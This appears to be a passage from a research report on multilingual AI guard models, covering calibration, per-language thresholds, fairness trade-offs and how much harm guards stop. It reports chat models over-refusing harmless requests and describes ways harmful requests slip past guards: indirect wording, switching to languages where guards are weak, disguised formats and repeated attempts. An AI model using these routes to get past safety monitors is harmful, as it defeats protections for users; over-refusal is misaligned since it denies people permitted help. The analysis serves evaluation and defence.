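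π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
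| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube's system was right 98.9 percent of the time while missing nearly every violation. The high recall figures of X, TikTok and Pinterest seem to come from samples in which most items broke the rules, perhaps because the platforms tested their systems mainly on content already flagged, which would be verification bias. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy cannot all come from one set of items, since a precision of 94 percent and a recall of 95 percent imply an accuracy of at least 89 percent, higher than Snapchat reported. It may have averaged results from several countries or systems. If other platforms did the same, the shares of violating items implied by their figures are unreliable too.

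If X's figures do come from a single sample, its system has a false positive rate of about 0.6 percent. In a language where 1 percent of posts broke the rules, the same error rates would lower precision from the published 99.8 percent to about 63 percent, and a moderator would have to read about 60 percent more alerts to find each violation.

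## Whether every language should have the same threshold

When reviewers for one language get too many false alarms, the operator can raise the guard's threshold for that language alone. But then two users who send the same request in different languages may be treated differently. A single threshold does not guarantee equal treatment either, because the same score can mean different things in different languages.

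### What a score of 0.95 means

Most guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* explains that testers get a score by rescaling the raw values the model assigns to the two words so that they add up to 1. The score for "unsafe" can be read as a probability of harm only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that 95 percent of requests scored 0.95 are harmful, and likewise for every other score.

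Calibration depends on prevalence. Suppose developers calibrated a guard on data that were half harmful, so that items scoring 0.95 included 19 harmful ones for each harmless one. If only 1 percent of live requests are harmful, there are 99 harmless requests for each harmful one, and a score of 0.95 goes to 19 harmful requests for every 99 harmless ones. The probability that a request with that score is harmful is then 19 / 118, or about 16 percent.

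The general correction is:

corrected odds of harm = odds from the score × new prior odds / old prior odds

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses a case-control study of a disease to illustrate how to correct a classifier's scores for a change in prevalence, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the correction formula for two classes. For this guard, a score of 0.95 means a 50 percent chance of harm at a prevalence of 5 percent, and a 1.9 percent chance at 0.1 percent.

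The guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text. The paper states that its formula for turning this comparison into a probability holds "under equal class priors", which means assuming that half the texts are harmful. For many guards, the assumed prevalence is harder to establish. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) infers it from a model's own probabilities, but in a simulation the estimate became less accurate as the model's calibration worsened.

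The new prevalence may be unknown too. Saerens and colleagues suggest correcting all the scores with a guess at the prevalence, using the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeating until the guess stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a classifier trained on two equally common classes. When the true share of one class was 10 percent, the average estimate was 14.7 percent. They did not test lower shares, but an error of that size would make the estimate useless in a language where 1 percent of requests are harmful. It is safer to estimate the prevalence from a random sample labeled by humans.

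The correction also assumes that scores within each class, harmful and harmless, have the same distribution as in the calibration data. A different mix of requests breaks this assumption. Suppose a language community sends many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that a harmless request there is three times as likely to score 0.95 as one in the calibration data. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the probability that a request with that score is harmful is then about 6 percent instead of 16 percent.

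### How well scores hold up across languages

Guards are often poorly calibrated even in English. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and measured the average gap between each guard's confidence and its accuracy. WildGuard had the smallest average gap on prompts, 14.4 percentage points, but its gap ranged from 4.4 to 33.8 points across benchmarks. Most guards were overconfident, with many scores near the extremes. Hu (2026) found an average gap of 13 points for four guards in *Safety-Flag*, using English items of which about half were harmful.

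Overconfidence matters more after a guard model's scores are corrected for the prevalence of harmful content in each language. If the model was trained on data that was half harmful, a score of 0.99 becomes a probability of 50 percent in a language where 1 percent of content is harmful. If the score should have been 0.85, the true probability is only about 5 percent.

Developers can often reduce a model's overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by one fitted number. Hu did this for six general-purpose language models and cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict. But temperature scaling cannot make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) proves that any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold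 unchanged.

The evidence on calibration across languages is thinner, but it shows that scores can shift a lot. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages on implicit hate and on harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a quotation of a slur by someone objecting to it. On the harmless statements, the typical score of a multilingual toxicity classifier was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the same default threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it flagged more of the harmless statements in Portuguese (58 percent, against 42 percent in French) but missed more of the implicit hate in French (54 percent, against 25 percent in Portuguese).

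A lower threshold can help when scores in a language are lower overall but harmful requests still score above harmless ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports this pattern in three chat models. In languages with little training data, a measure of harmfulness taken from each model's internal activity was lower but still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

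Changing the threshold helps much less if the guard cannot tell harmful text from harmless text. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 9 to 24 percent of the implicit hate in nine of the languages that Sabadin and colleagues tested, but 63 percent in Arabic and 77 percent in Hindi written in Latin letters. The area under its ROC curve was only 0.59 for the Arabic text and 0.54 for the Hindi, little better than guessing. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that the guard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so it may do better in its intended use.

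### The threshold with the lowest cost

Once an operator has a corrected probability of harm, choosing a threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. If a request has probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

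p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan gives a more general version that also counts any losses from correct decisions, such as the time a reviewer spends confirming a true flag.

If the cost ratio is the same in every language, so is the threshold for the corrected probability. The threshold for the raw score still varies by language, because the correction depends on prevalence. The next table shows the raw thresholds for a guard calibrated on data in which half the examples are harmful.

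| Prevalence | Miss as bad as a false alarm | Miss 50 times as bad | Miss 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

An operator who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should flag a request that scores 0.60 in a language where 5 percent of requests are harmful, but not in one where 1 percent are.

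Severe harms can justify very low precision. If missing a request for help with a biological weapon is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth flagging any request with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being one. The ratio between these harms also depends on whether a flag leads to a second check or a suspended account. A miss may also be worse in a language where people have few other protections, so an operator could reasonably use different ratios in different languages.

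The best model also depends on prevalence and on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, as with Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma earlier. When both errors were equally bad and 5 percent or less of the content was harmful, the best model in Hu's comparison was OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54 percent of harmful items. A program that flagged nothing would have made even fewer errors. But almost no operator would switch off its guard in a language with little harmful content, which suggests that few operators consider the two errors equally bad.

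### Fitting a threshold on labelled data

If a guard ranks requests well but its scores are poor estimates of probability, an operator can try several thresholds on labelled data and choose the best. The threshold they choose depends on the proportion of harmful content in those data, as Górski and colleagues found with their Polish guard, Baszta.

Górski and colleagues first fitted a temperature and a threshold for each category of harm on part of Gadzi Język, choosing the settings that gave the highest F1. Every prompt in Gadzi Język is harmful, and nearly all concern crime. Because there were so few other prompts to flag wrongly, the best threshold for crime was 0.025. The fitted temperature also raised the crime score of a typical safe text from about 0.04 to about 0.30. With these settings, Baszta flagged every safe text in a separate Polish test.

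The developers then refitted the same model on a set of Polish texts that was 39 percent safe. The share of safe texts it flagged fell from 100 to 5.5 percent, but its macro F1 on Gadzi Język also fell, from 0.700 to 0.496. Górski and colleagues concluded that no single setting would give the guard both its high benchmark score and few false alarms.

The 5.5 percent figure is probably too low for real traffic because the safe texts came from the same sources as the training data, and about 5 percent of the texts in the set also appeared in the training data. With the same refitted thresholds, Baszta had a false positive rate of 35.7 percent on PolyGuard-PL. Harmful texts also made up 61 percent of the refitting set, so the thresholds suit a prevalence far above that of ordinary requests.

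Separate thresholds work best when the labelled data used to set them closely match live traffic. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) fitted separate thresholds for English, Spanish and Italian in a contest to recognise slurs that a community has reclaimed. These thresholds usually raised F1 by two to five percentage points. An operator whose labelled data differ from live traffic should expect a smaller gain, or none.

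*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable fitted thresholds can be across many languages. The study used three commercial models, rather than guards, to sort requests to a voice assistant by purpose in 51 languages. Software acted on an answer only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9. Even when a model was right in both English and another language, its English answer passed the threshold more often, by an average of 9 to 12 percentage points.

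Yao and colleagues then fitted a threshold for each language, aiming for an error rate of at most 5 percent among the answers the software acted on. On new requests, the error rate exceeded the target about half the time. The software still acted on a larger share of requests in English than in other languages, by an average of 17 to 19 percentage points. Translating requests into English before classifying them almost closed the gap at the 0.9 threshold. For a guard, though, translation could remove the slang or insult that made a request harmful.

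### Why the error measures cannot all be equal

If prevalence differs between languages, no set of thresholds can give an imperfect guard the same precision, false positive rate and miss rate in every language.

The proof came out of a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, because 51 percent of the black defendants in the data reoffended and 39 percent of the white ones did. The measures obey this equation:

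false positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two languages have the same precision and miss rate but a different prevalence of harmful requests, their false positive rates must differ. For a precision of 50 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent, the false positive rate must be 4.7 percent where 5 percent of requests are harmful, and 0.09 percent where 0.1 percent are. If the false positive rate is instead 0.09 percent in both languages and precision stays at 50 percent, the guard catches only 1.7 percent of harmful requests in the language with more harm.

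Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before a threshold is applied. Scores can be calibrated in each group, with the same average for harmful cases in both groups and the same average for harmless cases, only if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

The reason is that calibrated scores must average out to the prevalence. If harmful requests have an average score of x and harmless ones an average of y, then:

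π × x + (1 − π) × y = π

Rearranging gives y / (1 − x) = π / (1 − π). Two languages with different prevalence can both satisfy this with the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction. They do not recommend giving up any particular condition.

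### Five ways to set the thresholds

The following example compares five policies. In language A, 5 percent of requests are harmful. The guard misses 10 percent of them and flags 5 percent of harmless requests, which gives it a precision of 48.6 percent. In language B, 0.1 percent of requests are harmful. The guard gives both harmful and harmless requests lower scores in language B than in language A, and it separates them slightly less well.

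The table shows what each policy does to 100,000 requests in B, of which 100 are harmful. The threshold in A is the same under every policy. We assume that scores for harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless requests average 0 in A and −0.4 in B, while harmful ones average 2.93 in A and 2.1 in B.

| Policy | False positive rate in B | Miss rate in B | Precision in B | False alarms | Misses |
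|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as A | 2.0% | 32% | 3.2% | about 2,040 | 32 |
| Same false positive rate | 5.0% | 20% | 1.6% | 4,995 | 20 |
| Same precision | 0.01% | 87% | 48.6% | 13 | 87 |
| Same miss rate | 11.1% | 10% | 0.8% | about 11,100 | 10 |
| Lowest total cost | 0.1% | 71% | 20% | about 115 | 71 |

In the last row, a miss counts about 11 times as much as a false alarm, so A's existing threshold gives A the lowest weighted total of errors.

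Using one threshold is simple and easy to audit. It doesn't require labelled data in each language, and nobody has to defend a stricter setting for one community. But it treats people equally only if the guard scores similar content the same way in every language. In the example, users in B have fewer false alarms than users in A but three times the miss rate, because the guard gives lower scores in B.

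Equal false positive rates protect innocent users, because a harmless request is equally likely to be flagged in any language. The operator can also measure these rates without finding many harmful requests. But a guard model can have a low false positive rate in a language and still miss much of the harmful content. The smallest Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 23 percent of the harmless statements in Latin-script Hindi, the lowest rate of the 11 languages that Sabadin and colleagues tested. Hindi speakers would therefore look the best treated if a report gave only false positive rates, yet the model missed 72 percent of the implicit hate in Latin-script Hindi. In English, it wrongly flagged 41 percent of the harmless statements and missed 15 percent of the implicit hate.

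The argument for equal precision is strong if a flag leads directly to a penalty, because suspended users in every language are then equally likely to have deserved it. Equal precision also spares reviewers in low-prevalence languages from reading thousands of false alarms. But it leaves the people the guard is supposed to protect worse off, because in B the guard would miss 87 of the 100 harmful requests.

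Setting thresholds so that the guard misses the same share of harmful requests in every language suits harms such as threats or encouragement to self-harm, where a victim should not have less protection because of the language someone used. Measuring that share requires many known harmful requests in each language, which are hard to find where harm is rare. Equal miss rates also cause the most false alarms for communities whose language the guard classifies poorly. With an area under the ROC curve of 0.59, as in the Arabic test, and assuming bell-shaped scores, the guard would have to flag about four-fifths of harmless requests to miss only 10 percent of harmful ones.

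Minimising the total harm from errors gives a miss the same weight in both languages, and likewise a false alarm. This does the least harm overall if the estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is right, but it doesn't limit how unevenly the harm falls. In B, 71 percent of harmful requests get through because they are too rare to justify more false alarms. The result also depends heavily on that estimate, which is a guess. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, minimising total harm would lower B's miss rate and raise its false positive rate, both to about 11 percent.

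### Judging a request by its community

A threshold based on prevalence treats people partly according to what other speakers of their language do. In the earlier table, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the software flags a harmless request that scores 0.60 in a language where 5 percent of requests are harmful. It allows a harmless request with the same score in a language where 0.1 percent are harmful. The first user did nothing to deserve the difference. If the first language is spoken mostly by one ethnic minority, the policy amounts to suspecting members of that minority more than other people.

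Doctors also use prevalence when they interpret a test, and ignoring it can harm people too. If the operator keeps the threshold low in a language with little harmful content, nearly everyone flagged there has written nothing harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues make a related argument for calibration. If the same score means a different risk in two groups, whoever acts on the scores has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

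The comparison with medicine is weaker when a flag leads to a penalty. A patient usually benefits when a doctor looks harder for a disease, while a user whose request is blocked may lose an answer and gain nothing. Chouldechova makes the same distinction, limiting her analysis of unequal impact to cases where a high-risk rating brings a stricter penalty rather than help.

Setting thresholds by prevalence can also create a feedback loop. A lower threshold produces more flags, and if the operator mistakes flags for harmful requests, the estimated prevalence rises and seems to justify a still lower threshold. Pollanen describes a similar problem in policing. In a simplified model, heavily policed people who do not reoffend still collect more recorded "risk factors", so the best achievable precision is lower for their group than for a less policed group, even if both reoffend at the same rate.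 A system that counted past flags against an account could create the same problem for users of a closely watched language. If a language has a high threshold, people who want to misuse the system may switch to it, which would raise the prevalence there.

Adjusting thresholds for differences in how the guard scores languages is easier to defend than adjusting them for prevalence. If harmless Portuguese statements score higher than equivalent French ones, a higher threshold for Portuguese corrects a fault in the guard and doesn't rely on how other Portuguese speakers behave.

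An operator can also use prevalence to decide which requests get a second check, while requiring equally strong evidence in every language before blocking a request or penalising a user. Suppose a guard is calibrated on data in which half the requests are harmful, and the operator blocks only requests that score at least 0.999. A request that scores exactly 0.999 has a 50 percent chance of being harmful in a language where 0.1 percent of requests are harmful, and a 98 percent chance in one where 5 percent are. Speakers of both languages face the same standard for blocking, and requests that score lower go to another guard or a reviewer. But developers would have to show that a score of 0.999 means the same thing in each language. In the calibration data, only one in a thousand requests with that score should be harmless, so checking this would take thousands of labelled requests with scores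 that high in each language.

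## How much harm is stopped in each language

Every threshold lets some harmful requests through. If N requests arrive in a language, the number that get past the guard is:

harmful requests past the guard = N × π × (1 − Se)

How much harm a guard stops depends on its sensitivity as well as on prevalence, so more harm can get through in a language with fewer harmful requests. The next table compares two languages with 100,000 requests each. The guard has a specificity of 95 percent in both, but it misses far more harmful requests in language B.

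| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 0.3% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 300 |
| Harmful requests past the guard | 100 | 150 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.89% | 99.84% |
| Negative predictive value if the guard flagged nothing | 99% | 99.7% |

Language B has less than a third as many harmful requests as language A, but 50 percent more harmful requests get past the guard in B than in A. The prevalence in B would have to fall to 0.2 percent for the guard to miss the same number in both languages.

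Real guards have such gaps too. The results for Llama Guard 3 8B in *SEA-SafeguardBench* imply that it caught about 79 percent of harmful prompts in English and 57 percent of the same prompts in Burmese, with similar false positive rates. At those rates, more harm would get through in Burmese than in English unless harmful requests were less than half as common in Burmese. The gap was much wider for the smaller Llama Guard 3 1B, which caught about 73 percent in English and 10 percent in Burmese.

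### Why negative predictive value reassures falsely

An operator who compared only negative predictive values would see almost no difference between A and B. Both values are close to 100 percent because nearly all requests are harmless, and even a guard that flags nothing reaches 99 percent in A.

Some guards flag nothing in a language. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 600 general Burmese prompts in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, although 349 were harmful. If 0.1 percent of live Burmese requests were harmful and the service still flagged nothing, it would let every harmful request through, yet its negative predictive value would be 99.9 percent, about the same as in language A.

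Comparing the harmful share of requests before and after the guard is more informative. The share falls from 1 percent to 0.11 percent in language A and from 0.3 percent to 0.16 percent in language B.

When a guard's miss rate falls, the harm that gets through falls in the same proportion, whatever the prevalence. Lenin and colleagues report that further training cut their multilingual output guard's misses on PolyGuardPrompts by 76 percent, from 1,531 to 360. The reduction may be smaller in live use, because they based some of the training data on failures from that benchmark. These totals also cover 17 languages, so misses in any one language could have fallen only a little.

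### Harmful requests that the chat model also answers

A harmful request that gets past an input guard may still fail, because the chat model can refuse it. Let a be the share of harmful requests that the chat model would answer without a guard, and Se_a the guard's sensitivity on those requests alone. Then:

harmful answers the guard prevents = N × π × a × Se_a

harmful answers that remain = N × π × a × (1 − Se_a)

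Suppose the chat model would answer 20 percent of harmful requests in A and 40 percent in B. The guard catches 75 percent of the requests the model would answer in A and 40 percent of those in B, and its overall sensitivity is unchanged.

| Per 100,000 requests | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the guard flags | 900 | 150 |
| Harmful requests the chat model would answer | 200 | 120 |
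| Harmful answers the guard prevents | 150 | 48 |
| Harmful answers that remain | 50 | 72 |

The guard flags 900 harmful requests in A, but the chat model would have refused 750 of them anyway, so the guard prevents 150 harmful answers. The chat model answers 50 of the 100 harmful requests that the guard misses. Multiplying the 100 misses by the chat model's overall answer rate of 20 percent would give only 20 harmful answers, because the guard misses a larger share of the requests that the chat model answers than of those it refuses.

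Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found this weakness in four guards. The test used 647 harmful requests from English benchmarks, each in three versions that differed in how openly they stated their aim. Given eight tries at each version, Google's Gemma 4 answered 12 of the bluntest and 340 of the most indirect at least once. Karne set each guard to flag 1 percent of ordinary prompts. On the indirect versions, Qwen3Guard caught 55 percent of the requests that Gemma refused but only 26 percent of those it answered. Llama Guard 3 caught 26 and 4 percent, respectively, and GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 63 and 55 percent.

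Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often two safeguards fail on the same request. If the guard misses a share m of harmful requests and the chat model answers a share a, then:

share on which both fail = m × a + ρ × √(m × (1 − m) × a × (1 − a))

Here ρ is the correlation between the guard's failures and the chat model's. Karne's figures for Qwen3Guard imply a correlation of about 0.3. If the failures were uncorrelated, about 205 of the 647 indirect requests would have got past both the guard and the chat model, but about 250 did. A guard that failed on exactly the requests the chat model answered would add no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this point about safety techniques in general.

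Adding a second guard barely helped in Karne's test. Of 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the best single guard let 153 through and the best pair let 108 through. But the pair also raised more false alarms, and when Karne adjusted the single guard's threshold to give a similar false positive rate, it let only 116 through. Retraining worked better, though it led to some extra false alarms. After Qwen3Guard was trained on requests in all three styles, its sensitivity on the requests Gemma answered rose from 24 to 89 percent.

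### How much of the refusing the guard does

Tests of a guarded system often report only the total number of refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the guard's blocks separately from the chat model's own refusals. The two are easy to tell apart because each block replaces the reply with a fixed message. They put WildGuard in front of two chat models and sent 100 disguised harmful prompts in each test. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the chat models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard's share of the refusals was 41 to 45 percent.

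The share was zero when requests arrived in a format that WildGuard could not read. It was 99 percent when the testers gave WildGuard the undisguised request, which an operator could not do in practice. All three settings would look the same in a table of total refusals.

Even the guard's share of refusals overstates the harm it prevents, because the chat model would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. In the realistic setting, the guard reduced harmful answers by only 9 to 20 per 100 prompts, so roughly a third to two-thirds of its blocks prevented a harmful answer.

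Zhang and colleagues did not compare languages, but a guard that flags nothing in Burmese would also account for none of the harm stopped in that language. If the chat model refused most harmful Burmese requests by itself, the total harm stopped would still look good. The operator might then switch to a more permissive chat model, believing that the guard would catch what the new model let through.

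An operator can measure how much harm the guard stops in a language by running the same requests with and without it and comparing the harmful answers. Combining rates measured on separate components is less reliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined rates this way for a stack of seven safeguards and estimated a false refusal rate of 60 percent, but the assembled stack's rate was 83 percent. They also underestimated the share of attacks that got through.

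### How chat models' refusals differ by language

The share of harmful requests that a chat model answers also varies by language, though not always in the same direction. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human judgements of chat models' replies, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Aziz and colleagues found that chat models often answered harmful requests in languages with little training data.

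Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found many exceptions in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, though they tested chat models rather than guards. They sent 315 harmful prompts, ten times each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of models from five families. In 22 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. The Grok models gave unsafe replies 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts explained little of this gap, since only 2.2 percent of Grok's replies showed incomprehension.

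The 22 configurations come from fewer than 22 models, because the researchers ran each model at several settings that control randomness. Sixteen were Grok and four were DeepSeek. But on a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, this time including eight from OpenAI's GPT family.

How much harm a guard stops in a language depends on which chat model it protects, because two chat models can have opposite problems in the same languages. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, found that outside English, Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5 7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages tested. A guard would therefore have more harm to prevent if it protected the Llama model.

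Treating every reply outside the refusal count as harmful would exaggerate the harm, especially in Indic languages. In the English tests of *Lost in Translation?* (2026), 39.3 percent of replies to harmful prompts counted as refusals and 4.7 percent as harmful answers. Most of the rest were legitimate refusals or neutral replies that fell into neither count. In Indic languages, many more replies fell into neither count, including evasive ones that did not refuse but contained nothing harmful.

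Software can also misclassify refusals as answers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared chat models' refusals with monitors that read the models' internal activity. At the same false alarm rate, the better type of monitor caught 44 percent of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32 percent. The true gap was smaller, because the software identified refusals from a list of phrases and missed those worded differently. An English list would miss nearly every refusal written in Thai, which would make the chat model look less safe in Thai and the guard look more useful.

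Few benchmarks are large enough to measure Se_a well. *AfriGuard* (2026) notes that African-language safety benchmarks typically have only a few hundred items per language. If a benchmark has 300 harmful prompts and the chat model answers 60 of them, a 50 percent estimate of the guard's sensitivity on those 60 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### What blocking costs harmless users

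If the operator blocks everything the guard flags, it blocks 4,950 harmless requests in language A and 4,985 in B. That is 33 for each harmful answer prevented in A and 104 in B, so users of B get less protection even though more of their harmless requests are blocked.

These figures assume that the chat model would have answered every harmless request, but chat models often refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that chat models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts in its test, and gave more off-target answers in African languages than in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the chat model Olmo refused 6.5 percent of such prompts in Amharic and 47.9 percent in Czech, while a Llama model refused 25.0 percent in Amharic and 11.3 percent in Czech. Blocking the same harmless Czech requests would therefore deprive users of fewer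 answers with Olmo than with Llama, because Olmo would have refused many of them anyway.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* tested Google's Gemma 3 27B with Llama Guard 3 8B blocking the requests it flagged. The share of safe replies rose from 91.5 to 96.8 percent, but the share of replies that were not refusals fell from 79.2 to 61.8 percent. A perfect guard, simulated with the reference labels, raises no false alarms, yet it lowered that second share further, to 54.6 percent, so false alarms cannot explain most of the fall. It removed 24.6 points of non-refusals but raised the share of safe replies by only 5.9 points, which means about three-quarters of the replies it removed were already safe.

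A gentler option was to pass flagged requests to the chat model with a warning. Safe replies then rose to 94.7 percent, and 69.3 percent of replies were still not refusals.

Blocking mostly harms people who send harmless requests about sensitive subjects. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studied people who used chatbots for mental health support, and they described feeling frustrated, insulted and watched after a refusal. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot treated it as a request for medical advice. Users wanted a chance to explain what they meant.

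*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers. A guard that returns a fixed refusal message therefore gives the kind of reply that users disliked most.

Some users leave after a refusal. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared nearly identical prompts in public chat logs that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of the 13 groups of conversations with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison exaggerates the effect for some models, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever reply they get. For the chatbot Koala, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment.

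Other users try again. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 percent of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Kireyev studied only English conversations, on sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and the chat model itself refused the requests. The figures may therefore not hold for guard blocks on ordinary products. The prompts also came from the riskier part of the traffic, so some of the users who left may have been people an operator would want to deter.

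Multilingual users can also switch language. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), students in Curaçao and Aruba talked with a chatbot that opened in English. When the topic changed from university life to local food and traditions, the share of messages in Papiamentu or Spanish rose from 15 to 24 percent, although the increase was statistically significant only with GPT. The study did not test refusals, so it does not measure how often users switch after being blocked. Someone who speaks only one language cannot switch, so a high false positive rate in that language would apply to all their harmless requests.

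### When misuse moves to a weaker language

People who want to misuse a chatbot, unlike patients with a disease, can choose a language because the guard is weak in it, even if they do not belong to the community that speaks it. The prevalence an operator measured last year may therefore understate the risk in that language.

Suppose users send 100 of the harmful requests in language B instead of language A, and the guard catches only half of those in B. The total stays at 1,300, but 40 more harmful requests get past the guard.

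| | Past the guard in A | Past the guard in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| After the move | 90 | 200 | 290 |

Repeated attempts widen the gap between languages. If a person tries three times and the guard's errors are independent, at least one attempt gets through 27 percent of the time when sensitivity is 90 percent, and 88 percent of the time when it is 50 percent. Errors on similar requests are seldom independent, so the true figures would probably be lower, but low sensitivity still helps a persistent user more than these counts of single requests suggest.

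Flag counts can hide a shift in harmful content from language A to language B. In the example, true flags fall from 900 to 810 in A and rise from 150 to 200 in B, so the total falls by 40. An operator could read this as a decline in misuse even though more harm is getting through.

An operator can calculate what would happen if prevalence rose, rather than rely on past prevalence. If harmful requests became as common in B as they were in A, 500 per 100,000 would get past the guard, compared with 150 before the move. The operator also has to find out which languages are weak, because they are not always those with the fewest speakers or the least training data. English was the weakest language for the Grok models that Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested.

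### Weighting harm by severity

The counts so far treat an insult and a request for help with a weapon as equal. To compare languages by the harm that gets through, an operator can give each category of harm a weight, w, and add up:

weighted harm = sum over categories of w × harmful answers that remain

Suppose the 50 harmful answers that remain in A are 49 insults and one piece of serious help with a weapon, while all 72 in B are insults. If each insult has a weight of 1, A has more weighted harm whenever the weapon answer has a weight above 23. Most people would give it a far higher weight, so A would be less well protected than B despite having fewer harmful answers.

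A guard's average sensitivity can hide a weakness in the gravest categories. Zhang, Patel and colleagues estimated how much harder each prompt was for chat models in another language than in English, after allowing for the model and the general difficulty of the language. The largest gaps were concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation, although some serious mistranslations produced extreme values. The study tested chat models rather than guards, but its results give operators a reason to check guards by category as well as by language.

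Zhang, Patel and colleagues also found that models which refused one kind of harm generally refused others, so an overall score is still useful for comparing chat models, but less useful for judging one model's performance on a particular harm. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, safeguards worked best against intellectual property violations and worst against jailbreaks, so adding more copyright requests to a test would raise the average score without improving safeguards against violence.

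A guard's severity labels may be too coarse for weighting harms. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes Qwen3Guard's labels as severity-aware, but an insult and a weapon request can both be labelled "unsafe". If a guard also reports the category of harm, as HaloGuard does, an operator can weight each category but still has to judge how bad each one is.

That judgement can differ between communities. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. Criticism is legal there, but insults can have legal consequences, so the same kind of answer could put a user at risk in Thailand but not elsewhere. The benchmark has a "sensitive" label for such cases, which counts as safe in a prompt and harmful in a response.

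The most serious requests are also the hardest to count. If one request in 100,000 is for serious help with a weapon, 37 percent of samples of 100,000 requests will contain none. An operator therefore has to measure the guard's sensitivity to such requests on a separate set of test prompts in each language.
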